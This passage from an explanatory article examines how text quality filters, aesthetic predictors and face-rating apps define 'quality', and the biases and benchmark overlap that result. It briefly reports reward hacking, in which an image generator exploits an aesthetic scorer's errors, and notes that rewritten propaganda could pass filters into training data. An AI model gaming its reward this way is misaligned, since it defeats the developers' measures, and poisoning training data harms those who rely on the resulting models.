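| Article is about Trump and the 2016 election instead of food | +35 |
| Article is about sports instead of food | +25 |
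| Article is twice as long | +9 |
| Article uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| County's rural share is 14 points lower | +1 |
| Share of local adults with degrees is 17 points higher | +1 |
| Local home values are twice as high | +1 |
| School has four times as many students | +1 |

The social effects are modest. A school's average score had a correlation of 0.27 with local home values, 0.30 with the share of adults with degrees, and −0.30 with the rural share of the population. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between schools, and all the local features together accounted for 14%. These features also overlap. When the researchers added the local Republican vote, home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect of their own.

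Small effects can add up, though. A school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would have an estimated average about 12 or 13 points higher than a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. That difference is only about a third of the gap between articles on the election and articles on food, but a strict threshold would magnify its effect, as in the earlier calculation with two groups.

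The study doesn't rule out the possibility that students at wealthier schools write better articles, but it does show that the filter's scores are a poor measure of several things people mean by good writing. News articles from factually reliable and unreliable outlets got much the same scores. For 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, non-fiction and novels scored higher than poetry and plays, which scored lower than even fan fiction.

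A developer could fairly answer that the filter was meant to remove rubbish, not to check facts or identify prize-winning writing. That is a good defence of using the filter, but a weaker one of calling its score "quality". Gururangan and colleagues also had no access to GPT-3's training data, so they could not show that the filter's selections changed how the model behaved.

### Scoring pages for educational value

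Many newer filters replace the reference set with a written description of a good page. For FineWeb-Edu, the best-known example, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic and another for covering some things relevant to education, even if the treatment is superficial or disorganised. It earns a third point if it is coherent and suitable for school use, a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, and a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. The instructions focus on what younger pupils learn because the researchers did not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

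Running Llama 3 over the whole of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the filter's developers trained a much smaller model to imitate Llama 3's ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, about four times as much. Model developers still use the stricter version, including in the training data for *EngGPT2* (2026).

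This design relies on a chain of proxies. The small model imitates Llama's ratings, Llama rates text using a rubric, and the rubric is a proxy for whatever makes text useful to learn from. Penedo and colleagues tested only the first step, by comparing the small model's ratings with additional ratings from Llama.

Writing in Wikipedia's style can raise a page's score even though the scoring instructions never mention Wikipedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in that style and told it to change the presentation but keep the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters were more sensitive to the change. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 3 after their originals had scored 2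 or less. Average FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

Part of this rise may be deserved, since a page that explains the same facts in a better order is easier to learn from, and the rubric rewards coherence. But people who applied the same rubric to 100 pages gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. The gap still suggests that Llama overrates some pages, and a small model that imitates Llama would learn the same mistake. Anybody who wants to get propaganda into a training set could also exploit this by rewriting it, which now costs very little.

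### Whose text the filters remove

The school newspaper study used one rebuilt filter, while *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen of the filters gave it lower scores than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, which suggests that a formal reference set does not always produce this bias.

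Deas and colleagues also ran an automatic detector for African American Language on the training sets. It found the language in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a share roughly thirty times smaller.

These results depend on a detector trained on tweets, which often makes mistakes on web pages. Native speakers checked some of the documents it had picked out from another web dataset and found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of those with its highest confidence scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter tests used the same detector at a similar confidence level, so some of the text that the filters marked down was probably junk. Even the documents that did have these features included song lyrics and companies' imitations of Black speech, which are a poor guide to how people talk.

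Penedo and colleagues provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on sorting web pages by dialect. They measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted other kinds of text. The measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Filtering for educational value improved perplexity on scientific papers from 32 to 23. On tweets associated with white users it worsened from 99 to 192, and on tweets associated with African American users from 247 to 575. The filter therefore made the model worse at informal writing in general, and somewhat more so for African American users, whose tweets it already predicted less well. (How a finished chatbot treats dialects also depends on its later training.)

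*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that quality filters leave most toxic text in place, so developers who want to remove it need other filters, which have their own biases. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters flagged. A widely used list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. In a smaller sample, two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That sample deliberately included many cases where the automated systems disagreed, so the filters may do better on typical text.

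### What developers gain

Developers keep using quality filters because models trained on the filtered text usually score better on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on equal amounts of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Training on the filtered text, FineWeb-Edu, raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

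Resemblance to a single respected source does less well. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, compared ways of choosing 30 billion tokens to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| How the text was chosen | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 43.2% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Resemblance to books | 44.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu's educational score | 45.8% |
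| Combination of 25 scores | 47.0% |

Choosing text that resembled Wikipedia gave slightly worse results than choosing text at random. It helped with general knowledge but hurt common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. Training on twice as much randomly chosen text gave a score of 45.7%, so the educational filter helped about as much as doubling the data.

The combined score uses measures of readability, reasoning, cleanliness and professional knowledge, among others. To decide how much each should count, Zhuang and colleagues tried many random sets of weights. For each set, they selected text, trained a small model on it and measured how well that model predicted a separate body of text. They then fitted a formula to the results to estimate the best weights. This is a more careful way to define quality than picking a favourite source, because it tests the weights, but the test only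 measures how well the selected text helps a model predict whatever text the researchers chose for the check.

### Whether the benchmarks share the filter's idea of quality

FineWeb-Edu selects pages suitable for teaching schoolchildren, and ARC asks questions from school science. It would be strange if the one didn't help with the other. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, report results for a wider range of tests, using models with a billion parameters:

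| Benchmark | What it tests | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (easy) | School science | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 35.6% | 41.8% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an everyday scene | 59.3% | 57.0% |

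Benchmark scores rise on the subjects that schools teach and fall slightly on everyday life. Penedo and colleagues knew about this trade-off and chose their threshold partly to limit it. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, however, the educational score also improved common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. So the benchmarks largely test for what the filter selects, but this overlap probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

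Messmer and colleagues' own filters, built for 20 languages, are more closely connected to the tests because their positive examples include questions from MMLU, one of the main benchmarks they report. The language model never trains directly on those questions, but the filter selects web pages that resemble them. Aware of the danger, the researchers removed every English training document that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark. Their filtered data still came out ahead overall, although its lead over FineWeb on MMLU fell from 3.7 points to 1.7, a drop that may be partly due to chance. This check removes only copied passages, so the filter still favors pages that resemble exams.

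Some users may want exactly that preference. A student who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis benefits if the model was trained on a lot of school science. But a benchmark can't provide independent evidence of quality when the developer has used it, or something very like it, to define quality. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a method that deliberately ties the definition of quality to benchmark results by having developers look for positive examples that improve a trained model's performance.

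Nait Saada and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the gains, that filtering makes the training data more like the reference set. They trained models on data selected with increasingly strict filters. Benchmark scores generally rose, but with most reference sets the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference set, and sometimes did worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. As in the chemistry example above, the filter favours the part of the reference set least like the ordinary web. In their experiments, that part happened to be the closest to the benchmark questions.

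Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a filter selects for quality in a broader sense. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict even the messier data better, because clean text is easier to learn from. Datasets with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test against datasets with more of them. Data selected by a quality filter did not pass, and they conclude that such filters should only be seen as a way to match the benchmarks better.

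Filtering too strictly can also make models worse by the developers' own standards. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 experiment by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's score was a poor stand-in for what the tasks needed. Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar decline when they filtered too strictly for resemblance to mathematical web pages. They advise using filters mainly to remove bad text, not to find a tiny subset of the best text. This fits the earlier finding that proxies are safest under mild selection.

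A developer who follows this advice still needs to know what the filter has made the model worse at. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain any African American Language, so a model could get much worse at understanding it without scoring any lower. Measuring perplexity on tweets, conversations and other everyday writing would reveal some of these losses and takes little compute.

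## Aesthetic scores for images

Image generators also learn from the web, where developers have to pick useful pictures out of billions of product shots, logos and blurry snapshots. Many use an aesthetic predictor, a model trained on human ratings to score how pleasing an image is. One of the most widely used is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, released it in 2022 through LAION, a non-profit he founded in 2021 to create open datasets and models.

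### From a picture to a number

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, first converts an image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. The predictor works from these numbers instead of the pixels. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting description get similar embeddings. Two photographs of a harbour at dusk therefore have similar embeddings even if hardly any of their pixels match.

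A small network then converts the embedding into a score. According to *aesthetic_scorer.py*, a copy of its code, the network has five layers, but none of them does more than multiply and add. Five steps of this kind are equivalent to one, so the network amounts to a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The x values make up the embedding, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores are close to the human ratings. A developer posting as RiversHaveWings (2021) had already fitted a similar sum to ratings of photographs and used it to make generated pictures more attractive.

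A weighted sum treats each feature the same way in every picture. If CLIP represented blur by raising one of the 768 numbers, blur would lower the scores of a passport photo and a photo of a speeding car by the same amount. More complex networks can treat blur differently in different pictures, and Schuhmann's *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) reports that some of them predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He chose the weighted sum anyway because its ranking of web images looked best to him. This is defensible, since most of the ratings were for other kinds of pictures, but it meant that one person's judgment decided which model to use.

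LAION applied the predictor to the 2.37 billion images in its collection that had English captions:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on images scoring at least 5, a fairly mild threshold. Researchers who refine existing generators often use images scoring at least 6.5, about one in 3,800. Most scores fall near the middle of the ten-point scale, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6.5 removes most of the remaining images.

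The master's thesis *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023) compared the predictor's scores for 20 pictures of buildings with crowd workers' ratings. The predictor's scores ranged only from 4.4 to 6.1, while people gave more extreme ratings. The scores accounted for about 24% of the variation in the pictures' average ratings, so they are a usable but loose guide, at least for buildings.

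Developers also use the score to judge generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that measured generators by the percentage of their images scoring above 6.5. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* recommends the same predictor for both filtering datasets and ranking images. Using one predictor for both hides its biases, as happens when text filters are paired with benchmarks that resemble them.

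Some developers train the image generator to raise an aesthetic score. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) describes reward hacking, in which the generator exploits the predictor's errors, after training with a newer aesthetic predictor. Its remedy is to also score a slightly noisy copy of each image and compare the two scores to offset the predictor's general bias.

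### Where the ratings came from

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from code repositories, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann explains how he made it. He combined three sets of rated images:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Users of an English-language photography contest site |
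| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

In the enthusiasts' set, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings. That set supplied about a third of the training images, so they probably determined close to 30% of all labels. The contest had far more voters, but their votes were averaged into one label per photograph. If every image counted equally in training, one enthusiast's rating had about 175 times as much influence as one contest vote.

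The enthusiasts warned in their documentation that the raters mostly came from the United States and Europe, and that their tastes would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". LAION also knew it needed more ratings. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky describe a plan to collect them from another volunteer community, which would rate images made with Stable Diffusion. The new ratings would not necessarily reflect different tastes. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, wants ratings from people who don't use image generators, or even computers. Taylor and colleagues found that LAION had not released a new predictor as of January 2026.

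The ratings were also answers to different questions. Schuhmann wanted to predict how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, but the contest's voters were judging how good a photograph was for a particular theme, such as skyscapes. The AVA paper reports that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores. The best photograph of something frightening could therefore get a lower score than an ordinary sunset. The predictor receives the picture without its theme, so it may learn that frightening subjects make a picture worse.

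Averaging also removed information about how much voters disagreed. AVA records how many voters gave each score, and its creators found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 9 and the other half give it a 3, while everybody gives a second photograph a 6. Both get a label of 6, so the predictor can't learn that some people loved the first one.

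### What scores above 6.5

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on LAION's selection of 1.2 billion images and on two art collections. In LAION's selection, the images scoring at least 6.5 came disproportionately from sites where photographers and independent artists show or sell their work, such as 500px and DeviantArt. The predictor therefore finds pictures that people made with some care, but researchers who train on these high-scoring images rely heavily on the work of independent artists, whose jobs image generators threaten.

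Captions mentioning women were more common in this subset than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The words "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" or "gays" in 102, and "non-binary" in none. Taylor and colleagues connect the result with the male gaze, the tradition in western art of depicting women to please male viewers.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Captions reflect the type of picture as well as the people in it. "Woman" might often describe a posed portrait, and "gay" a news photo or a poster. The audit didn't compare similar pictures of different people. In one of the art collections, nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres, with only 3 of 1,923 reaching 6.5. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested scorers on edited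 faces and found no clear pattern in the features that changed this predictor's score, although most newer scorers rewarded attractiveness. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on the subset gets few images whose captions mention LGBTQ+ people.

The first art collection came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of its 249,351 images reached 6.5. These are some of the results by department:

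| Department | Images | Scoring at least 6.5 | Share | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 1.5% | 5.73 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 0.4% | 4.86 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 0.2% | 4.93 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 0.003% | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0% | 4.71 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 0% | 4.65 |
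| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 0% | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 0% | 4.29 |

The second collection, WikiArt, consists mostly of modern western art. The predictor scored 208 of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, at 6.5 or higher, but only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Cityscapes had the largest share of high scores of any genre, with 12% reaching 6.5, compared with 4% of landscapes. Much of that lead may come from Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, another French cityscape painter, who had 376 high-scoring works between them. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, about 4% of other painters' cityscapes reached 6.5, the same as for landscapes.

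### Culture, format and realism

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, western tastes. A far smaller share of Asian Art images than of European Paintings images scored above 6.5. No department had more images above that threshold than Asian Art, but it is also one of the largest departments. At a lower threshold of 6, its share was close to the American Wing's, at 4.1% against 3.9%.

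The comparison with European Paintings is not quite fair either, because that department contains only paintings, while many others consist largely of photographed objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If the African, Egyptian and Islamic departments in the table had reached 6.5 as often as European sculpture did, they would have had fewer than one such image in total. Greek and Roman art, which western critics have admired for centuries, had the lowest median in the museum. The zeros therefore have more to do with how photographs of objects score than with which cultures made the objects.

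Format can't explain everything, though. All 177 of the museum's high-scoring images were by western or Japanese artists, and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. The museum also owns Chinese, Indian and Persian paintings, which are just as flat, and none of them reached 6.5. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare only paintings, matched for subject and date.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor could more accurately be called a measure of photorealism. A bias toward realism would explain the low scores for abstract art, and perhaps for traditions whose painters never aimed to make their work look like photographs. Filtering for realism would still remove more art from cultures that valued other qualities.

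A controlled experiment partly supports this. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and found that both changes lowered the score. Changing the brightness of the rest of the picture lowered it by a similar amount, so the predictor seems to give lower scores for tampering rather than for a particular skin tone. It had appeared to score darker skin higher on AI-generated faces, but this effect disappeared on real ones. Audits that use only generated images can therefore mislead.

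But a preference for photorealism doesn't explain all the results. Impressionist paintings scored as high as Realist ones, and Japanese woodblock prints scored well despite looking nothing like photographs. Dalí's meticulously detailed paintings of impossible scenes scored very low. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) finds that the predictor overrates anime and casual snapshots. The predictor may favour pleasant, recognisable scenes, whether or not they look like photographs. This would fit with the Computer Vision Center's *What makes an image beautiful* (2026), which observes that people's ratings often depend more on what a picture means than on its visual properties.

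### Predicting disagreement and personal taste

Some newer scorers are trained on data with even more of the disagreement removed. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the developers of the scorer HPSv3 trained it only on pairs of images where they were at least 95% confident of the raters' shared preference. Guo and colleagues then wrote prompts asking for deliberately unconventional pictures, such as ones with clashing colours or poor lighting. HPSv3 scored a picture that followed the prompt higher than one that didn't only 38% of the time, compared with 91% for plain CLIP, which had no training on preferences. HPSv3's training had evidently taught it to put conventional beauty ahead of the request.

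One alternative is to predict the whole distribution of ratings. A model called NIMA does this by estimating what share of people would give a picture each possible score. For the two photographs above that both averaged 6, it could predict votes clustered at 3 and 9 for the first and at 6 for the second. A developer could then keep pictures that a sizeable minority would love, instead of only those with a high average. AVA already contains the votes needed to train such a model.

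A distribution shows that people disagree but not who will like what. Personalised predictors try to supply this by learning from individual ratings. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, compared the two approaches on 31,220 photographs and 11,723 artworks. Their personalised model also received each rater's traits, such as age, education and experience with photography or art. The table shows how well each model's ranking matched people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

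| | NIMA, trained on group ratings | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of photographs | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Individual ratings of photographs | 0.570 | 0.741 |
| Average ratings of artworks | 0.806 | 0.783 |
| Individual ratings of artworks | 0.384 | 0.711 |

Developers usually test aesthetic predictors against average ratings. The group model does very well on that test, but it poorly predicts what a particular person thinks of a painting. Chen and colleagues prove that a model that receives only the image can never have a larger error in predicting the average rating than its average error in predicting individual ratings. If three people rate a picture 2, 6 and 10, a prediction of 6 matches the average exactly but misses the individual ratings by 2.7 points on average.

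The personalised model had already trained on other ratings by the same people. When Chen and colleagues tested models on groups left out of training, such as people of a particular age or education level, the match with individual ratings fell to between 0.45 and 0.59 for photographs and between 0.11 and 0.57 for artworks. Education made the most difference and gender very little. Experienced photographers were among the people whose tastes differed most from everyone else's, which is a reason for caution about a predictor trained largely on votes from a photography site.

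An improvement that takes fewer resources is to train on the average ratings of small random groups instead of everyone's average. For one model, this raised the match with individuals' ratings of photographs from 0.51 to 0.65 and barely affected its predictions of the overall average. The gain for artworks was much smaller, from 0.39 to 0.43.

Personalised scores work best for choosing which of several generated pictures to show a particular user. They are less useful for choosing training data, because all users share the same generator. For that purpose, Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture without rating its quality, such as how photorealistic it is. AVA's creators did something similar when they grouped contests into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Developers would still have to decide how much of each style to include, but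 other people could see and dispute the decision.

### Chatbots as judges of pictures

Developers can also ask a multimodal model (a chatbot that accepts images) to rate a picture as a particular kind of person would. This requires no new human ratings, but the model may rely on stereotypes. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same photographs that Chen and colleagues used. The models judged each picture's technical quality, appeal and the emotion it evoked. The study compared their answers with those of human raters grouped by gender, age and education.

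When given no information about the rater, 17 of the 19 models came closer to women's answers than to men's on all three tasks. When rating appeal, 17 were closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. These counts don't measure how much closer the models were to those groups, and the gaps may be small.

When the researchers specified the rater's gender, 17 of the 19 models came closer to men's answers on the emotion task, largely because they got worse at predicting women's. Of the 15 models with reported changes, 13 matched women's answers less well when told that the rater was a woman than when told nothing about the rater. Larger models generally changed their answers less from one group to another, and all 19 are now old, so current models may do better. Developers who want personalised scores from a model should first check that describing the user improves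 its predictions.

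## Apps and tools that judge people by resemblance

A program that scores portraits also scores the people in them, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Some apps judge people on purpose, by rating faces or altering them to look more attractive, and hiring software does something similar with résumés. These programs compare a person with people someone has already approved, so a person may get a low score just for being unusual.

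### What two million selfies had in common

*What a Deep Neural Network thinks about your #selfie* (2015) describes how Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained a neural network to tell good selfies from bad ones. He collected about 5 million images tagged #selfie and kept the 2 million or so that contained a face. Raw counts of likes would mostly have reflected how many followers each person had, so he sorted the selfies by the owner's follower count, with a small bonus for extra tags, and divided the sorted list into groups of 100. In each group, he labeled the 50 selfies with the most likes "good" and the other 50 "bad".

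The network had 140 million parameters and had already learned to recognise everyday objects. After a night of training, it classified 60% of new selfies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Karpathy knew his labels were unreliable, since a good selfie posted late at night might get few likes, but he argued that they only had to be right more often than not.

Karpathy then used the network to rank 50,000 new selfies. The top 100 included no men. The women mostly had long hair, and their faces were tilted slightly and filled about a third of the frame, with the forehead cropped off. The lighting was washed out, and many pictures had a filter or a white border. Popular Photography's *Researchers Taught a Neural Network To Evaluate Selfie Pictures* adds that the winners tended to be white and blonde, which Karpathy's list leaves out.

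Half of the selfies in the training data counted as good, so the good examples must have been far more varied than the top 100. People like selfies for many reasons that a network can't detect, such as a joke in the caption or affection for a friend. The network can only use visual features that are slightly more common in liked photos, and a selfie needs nearly all of them to reach the top 0.2%. Selecting only the highest-ranked selfies therefore turned a weak tendency across a million photos into a strict template.

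The labels also didn't separate the photo from the person. Adjusting for followers accounts for audience size, but not for why people follow the account or what they like about it. FlowingData (2015) raised this question of cause and effect about the resulting tips, which began with "Be female".

Karpathy also tried to improve existing selfies by having the network score many random crops of each and keeping the one with the highest score. The winning crops often cut off the forehead, and one removed the person who had taken the selfie. This is the kind of causal failure described earlier, because cropping gave the picture the features of a popular selfie without giving anyone a reason to like it.

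The network's ranking reflected more than looks. Karpathy found that style explained a good part of it, and several good-looking celebrities came near the bottom because of poor lighting or framing.

### FaceApp's "hot" filter

FaceApp, a selfie editor released in early 2017, could make people look older, change their apparent gender or, with a filter called "hot", supposedly make them more attractive. That April, users with darker skin noticed that the "hot" filter lightened their skin. The BBC's *FaceApp sorry for 'racist' filter that lightens skin to make users 'hot'* (2017) quotes a reviewer who tried the filter on a picture of a friend and found that it lightened her skin, removed her glasses and left her unrecognisable.

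Yaroslav Goncharov, FaceApp's founder, apologised and blamed "training set bias". He renamed the filter "spark" to remove any positive connotation, but The Fader's *The CEO Of FaceApp Has Apologized For Its Skin-Whitening “Hot” Filter* (2017) found that it still visibly lightened skin. The company removed it on 25 April, as Rao (2017) reports in *FaceApp Removes 'Spark' Filter Following Whitewashing Accusations*.

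"Training set bias" can refer to two different faults. One is unbalanced data, meaning that the developer has too few examples of some groups. The other is a biased label, meaning that the examples carry scores or categories that already express a norm, such as a preference for light skin. A simple formula shows why the difference matters. If a model learns how attractive a group is from n rated faces, then roughly

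learned average = unbiased average + label bias + sampling error

If ratings within the group have a standard deviation of one point, the sampling error is typically about 1/√n, or 0.2 points with 25 faces and 0.02 with 2,500. But if the raters take half a point off everybody in the group, rating more faces doesn't remove that half point and only makes the model reproduce it more exactly.

A developer who wants the "unbiased average" for beauty still has to choose whose ratings to treat as the standard, because nobody can measure beauty without asking people.

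Either fault could have made FaceApp's filter lighten skin. If the developers' pictures of attractive people showed mostly white people and their ordinary pictures did not, light skin would have helped distinguish the two sets, and the program would have learned to add it. More varied pictures of attractive people would have fixed that. But if whoever chose the pictures preferred lighter-skinned people within every group, adding more pictures chosen the same way would not have helped.

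Digital Trends (2017) blames a lack of diverse images and adds that FaceApp had reportedly developed the filter's AI in-house. The company didn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

### The Beauty.AI contest

In 2016, Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by algorithms. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white and only one had visibly dark skin, which embarrassed the organisers. Many news reports treated this as proof that the algorithms were biased.

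According to Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016), about 75% of entrants were white Europeans, so a contest that ignored ethnicity would have produced about 33 white winners on average. Motherboard's account implies 38, while Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counts 36. If each winner had a 75% chance of being white, there would be at least 36 white winners about 19% of the time and at least 38 about 5% of the time. Neither count is strong evidence of bias, though 38 would be considerably stronger evidence than 36.

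The single winner with dark skin is harder to assess because nobody reported how many entrants had dark skin. Motherboard reported that 7% of entrants were from India and 1% from Africa. If they were the only dark-skinned entrants, random selection would have produced three or four dark-skinned winners on average, and the chance of no more than one was about 12%. If dark-skinned entrants from elsewhere brought the share to 15%, that chance was below 1%.

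Reports differ on how many people entered. Motherboard and Quartz give 600,000. A Guardian report quoted by Haverford College gives roughly 6,000, and so does Digital Trends (2016), which interviewed one of the organisers. The lower figure seems more likely. If it is correct, only about 60 entrants were African, and even a fair contest would probably have had no African winner.

The organisers' statements about their algorithms are better evidence than the list of winners. Their chief technology officer told Motherboard that the data for estimating wrinkles contained many more white people than Indians. Their chief science officer said that the algorithms sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people if the light was dim. Both faults come from unbalanced data, and better data could fix them.

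The contest may have had a biased label as well. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database lists five algorithms, which assessed wrinkles, pimples and pigmentation, symmetry, apparent age, and resemblance to models and actors of the same age and ethnic group. Comparing people within their own group prevents some unfairness between groups, but casting directors and modelling agencies still set the standard within each one. If they favour lighter-skinned people, the algorithm will give lighter-skinned people higher scores.

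### Apps that give a face a number

PFPMaker's *Free AI Attractiveness Test*, which anyone can use on a phone, scores a face by comparing it with a fixed template. It measures the face's symmetry, the tilt of the eyes, the angle of the jaw and how close the proportions come to the golden ratio of 1.618. The company points out that the same photo always gets the same score, but that consistency doesn't show that the test measures beauty.

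FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test* uses a model trained on thousands of photos rated by 60 people. The company says the score estimates how appealing a particular photo is and does not measure the person. It also warns users not to compare people from different demographic groups, but users who get a low score may not read these caveats.

Other apps are aimed at followers of "looksmaxxing", an online movement popular with teenage boys that treats appearance as something to optimise. Austria (2026) tried three of the most popular apps for *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*. Before assessing anything, each app showed pictures of the ideal result, all with symmetrical features, light eyes, fair skin and prominent bones. None meaningfully checked the user's age. One of the apps, Umax, was downloaded an estimated 200,000 times in one month.

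In August 2026 several health professionals warned about these apps. *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026) links looksmaxxing to anxiety about appearance and to dangerous practices such as "bone smashing", in which people hit their own faces to reshape the bones. In the Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people*, the psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell argues that a number from a computer can feel like an objective finding, whereas an insult from a classmate is obviously one person's opinion. Some sites let users compete for the higher score while viewers mock the loser.

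Branley-Bell's argument is plausible, but no direct research yet shows that the scores cause eating disorders or risky behaviour. A simple survey of users could not establish cause, because teenagers who already worry about their looks are presumably more likely to ask for a rating.

### Testing the scorers on more faces

Testing a face scorer on thousands of photos gives far better evidence than looking at 44 contest winners. In *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, Hamel and Busch (2025) trained one model on SCUT-FBP5500, a set of 5,500 photos of Asian and white people rated by 60 volunteers. They trained another on MEBeauty, which has only 2,550 photos but covers six ethnic groups and was rated by about 300 people from varied backgrounds. They expected the more diverse set to produce a fairer model.

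First they ran the SCUT model on the MEBeauty photos. The table shows its average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the model's average errors from its scores gives the human averages:

| Group in the photos | Human raters | Model trained on Asian and white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| White | 0.62 | 0.65 |
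| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 |

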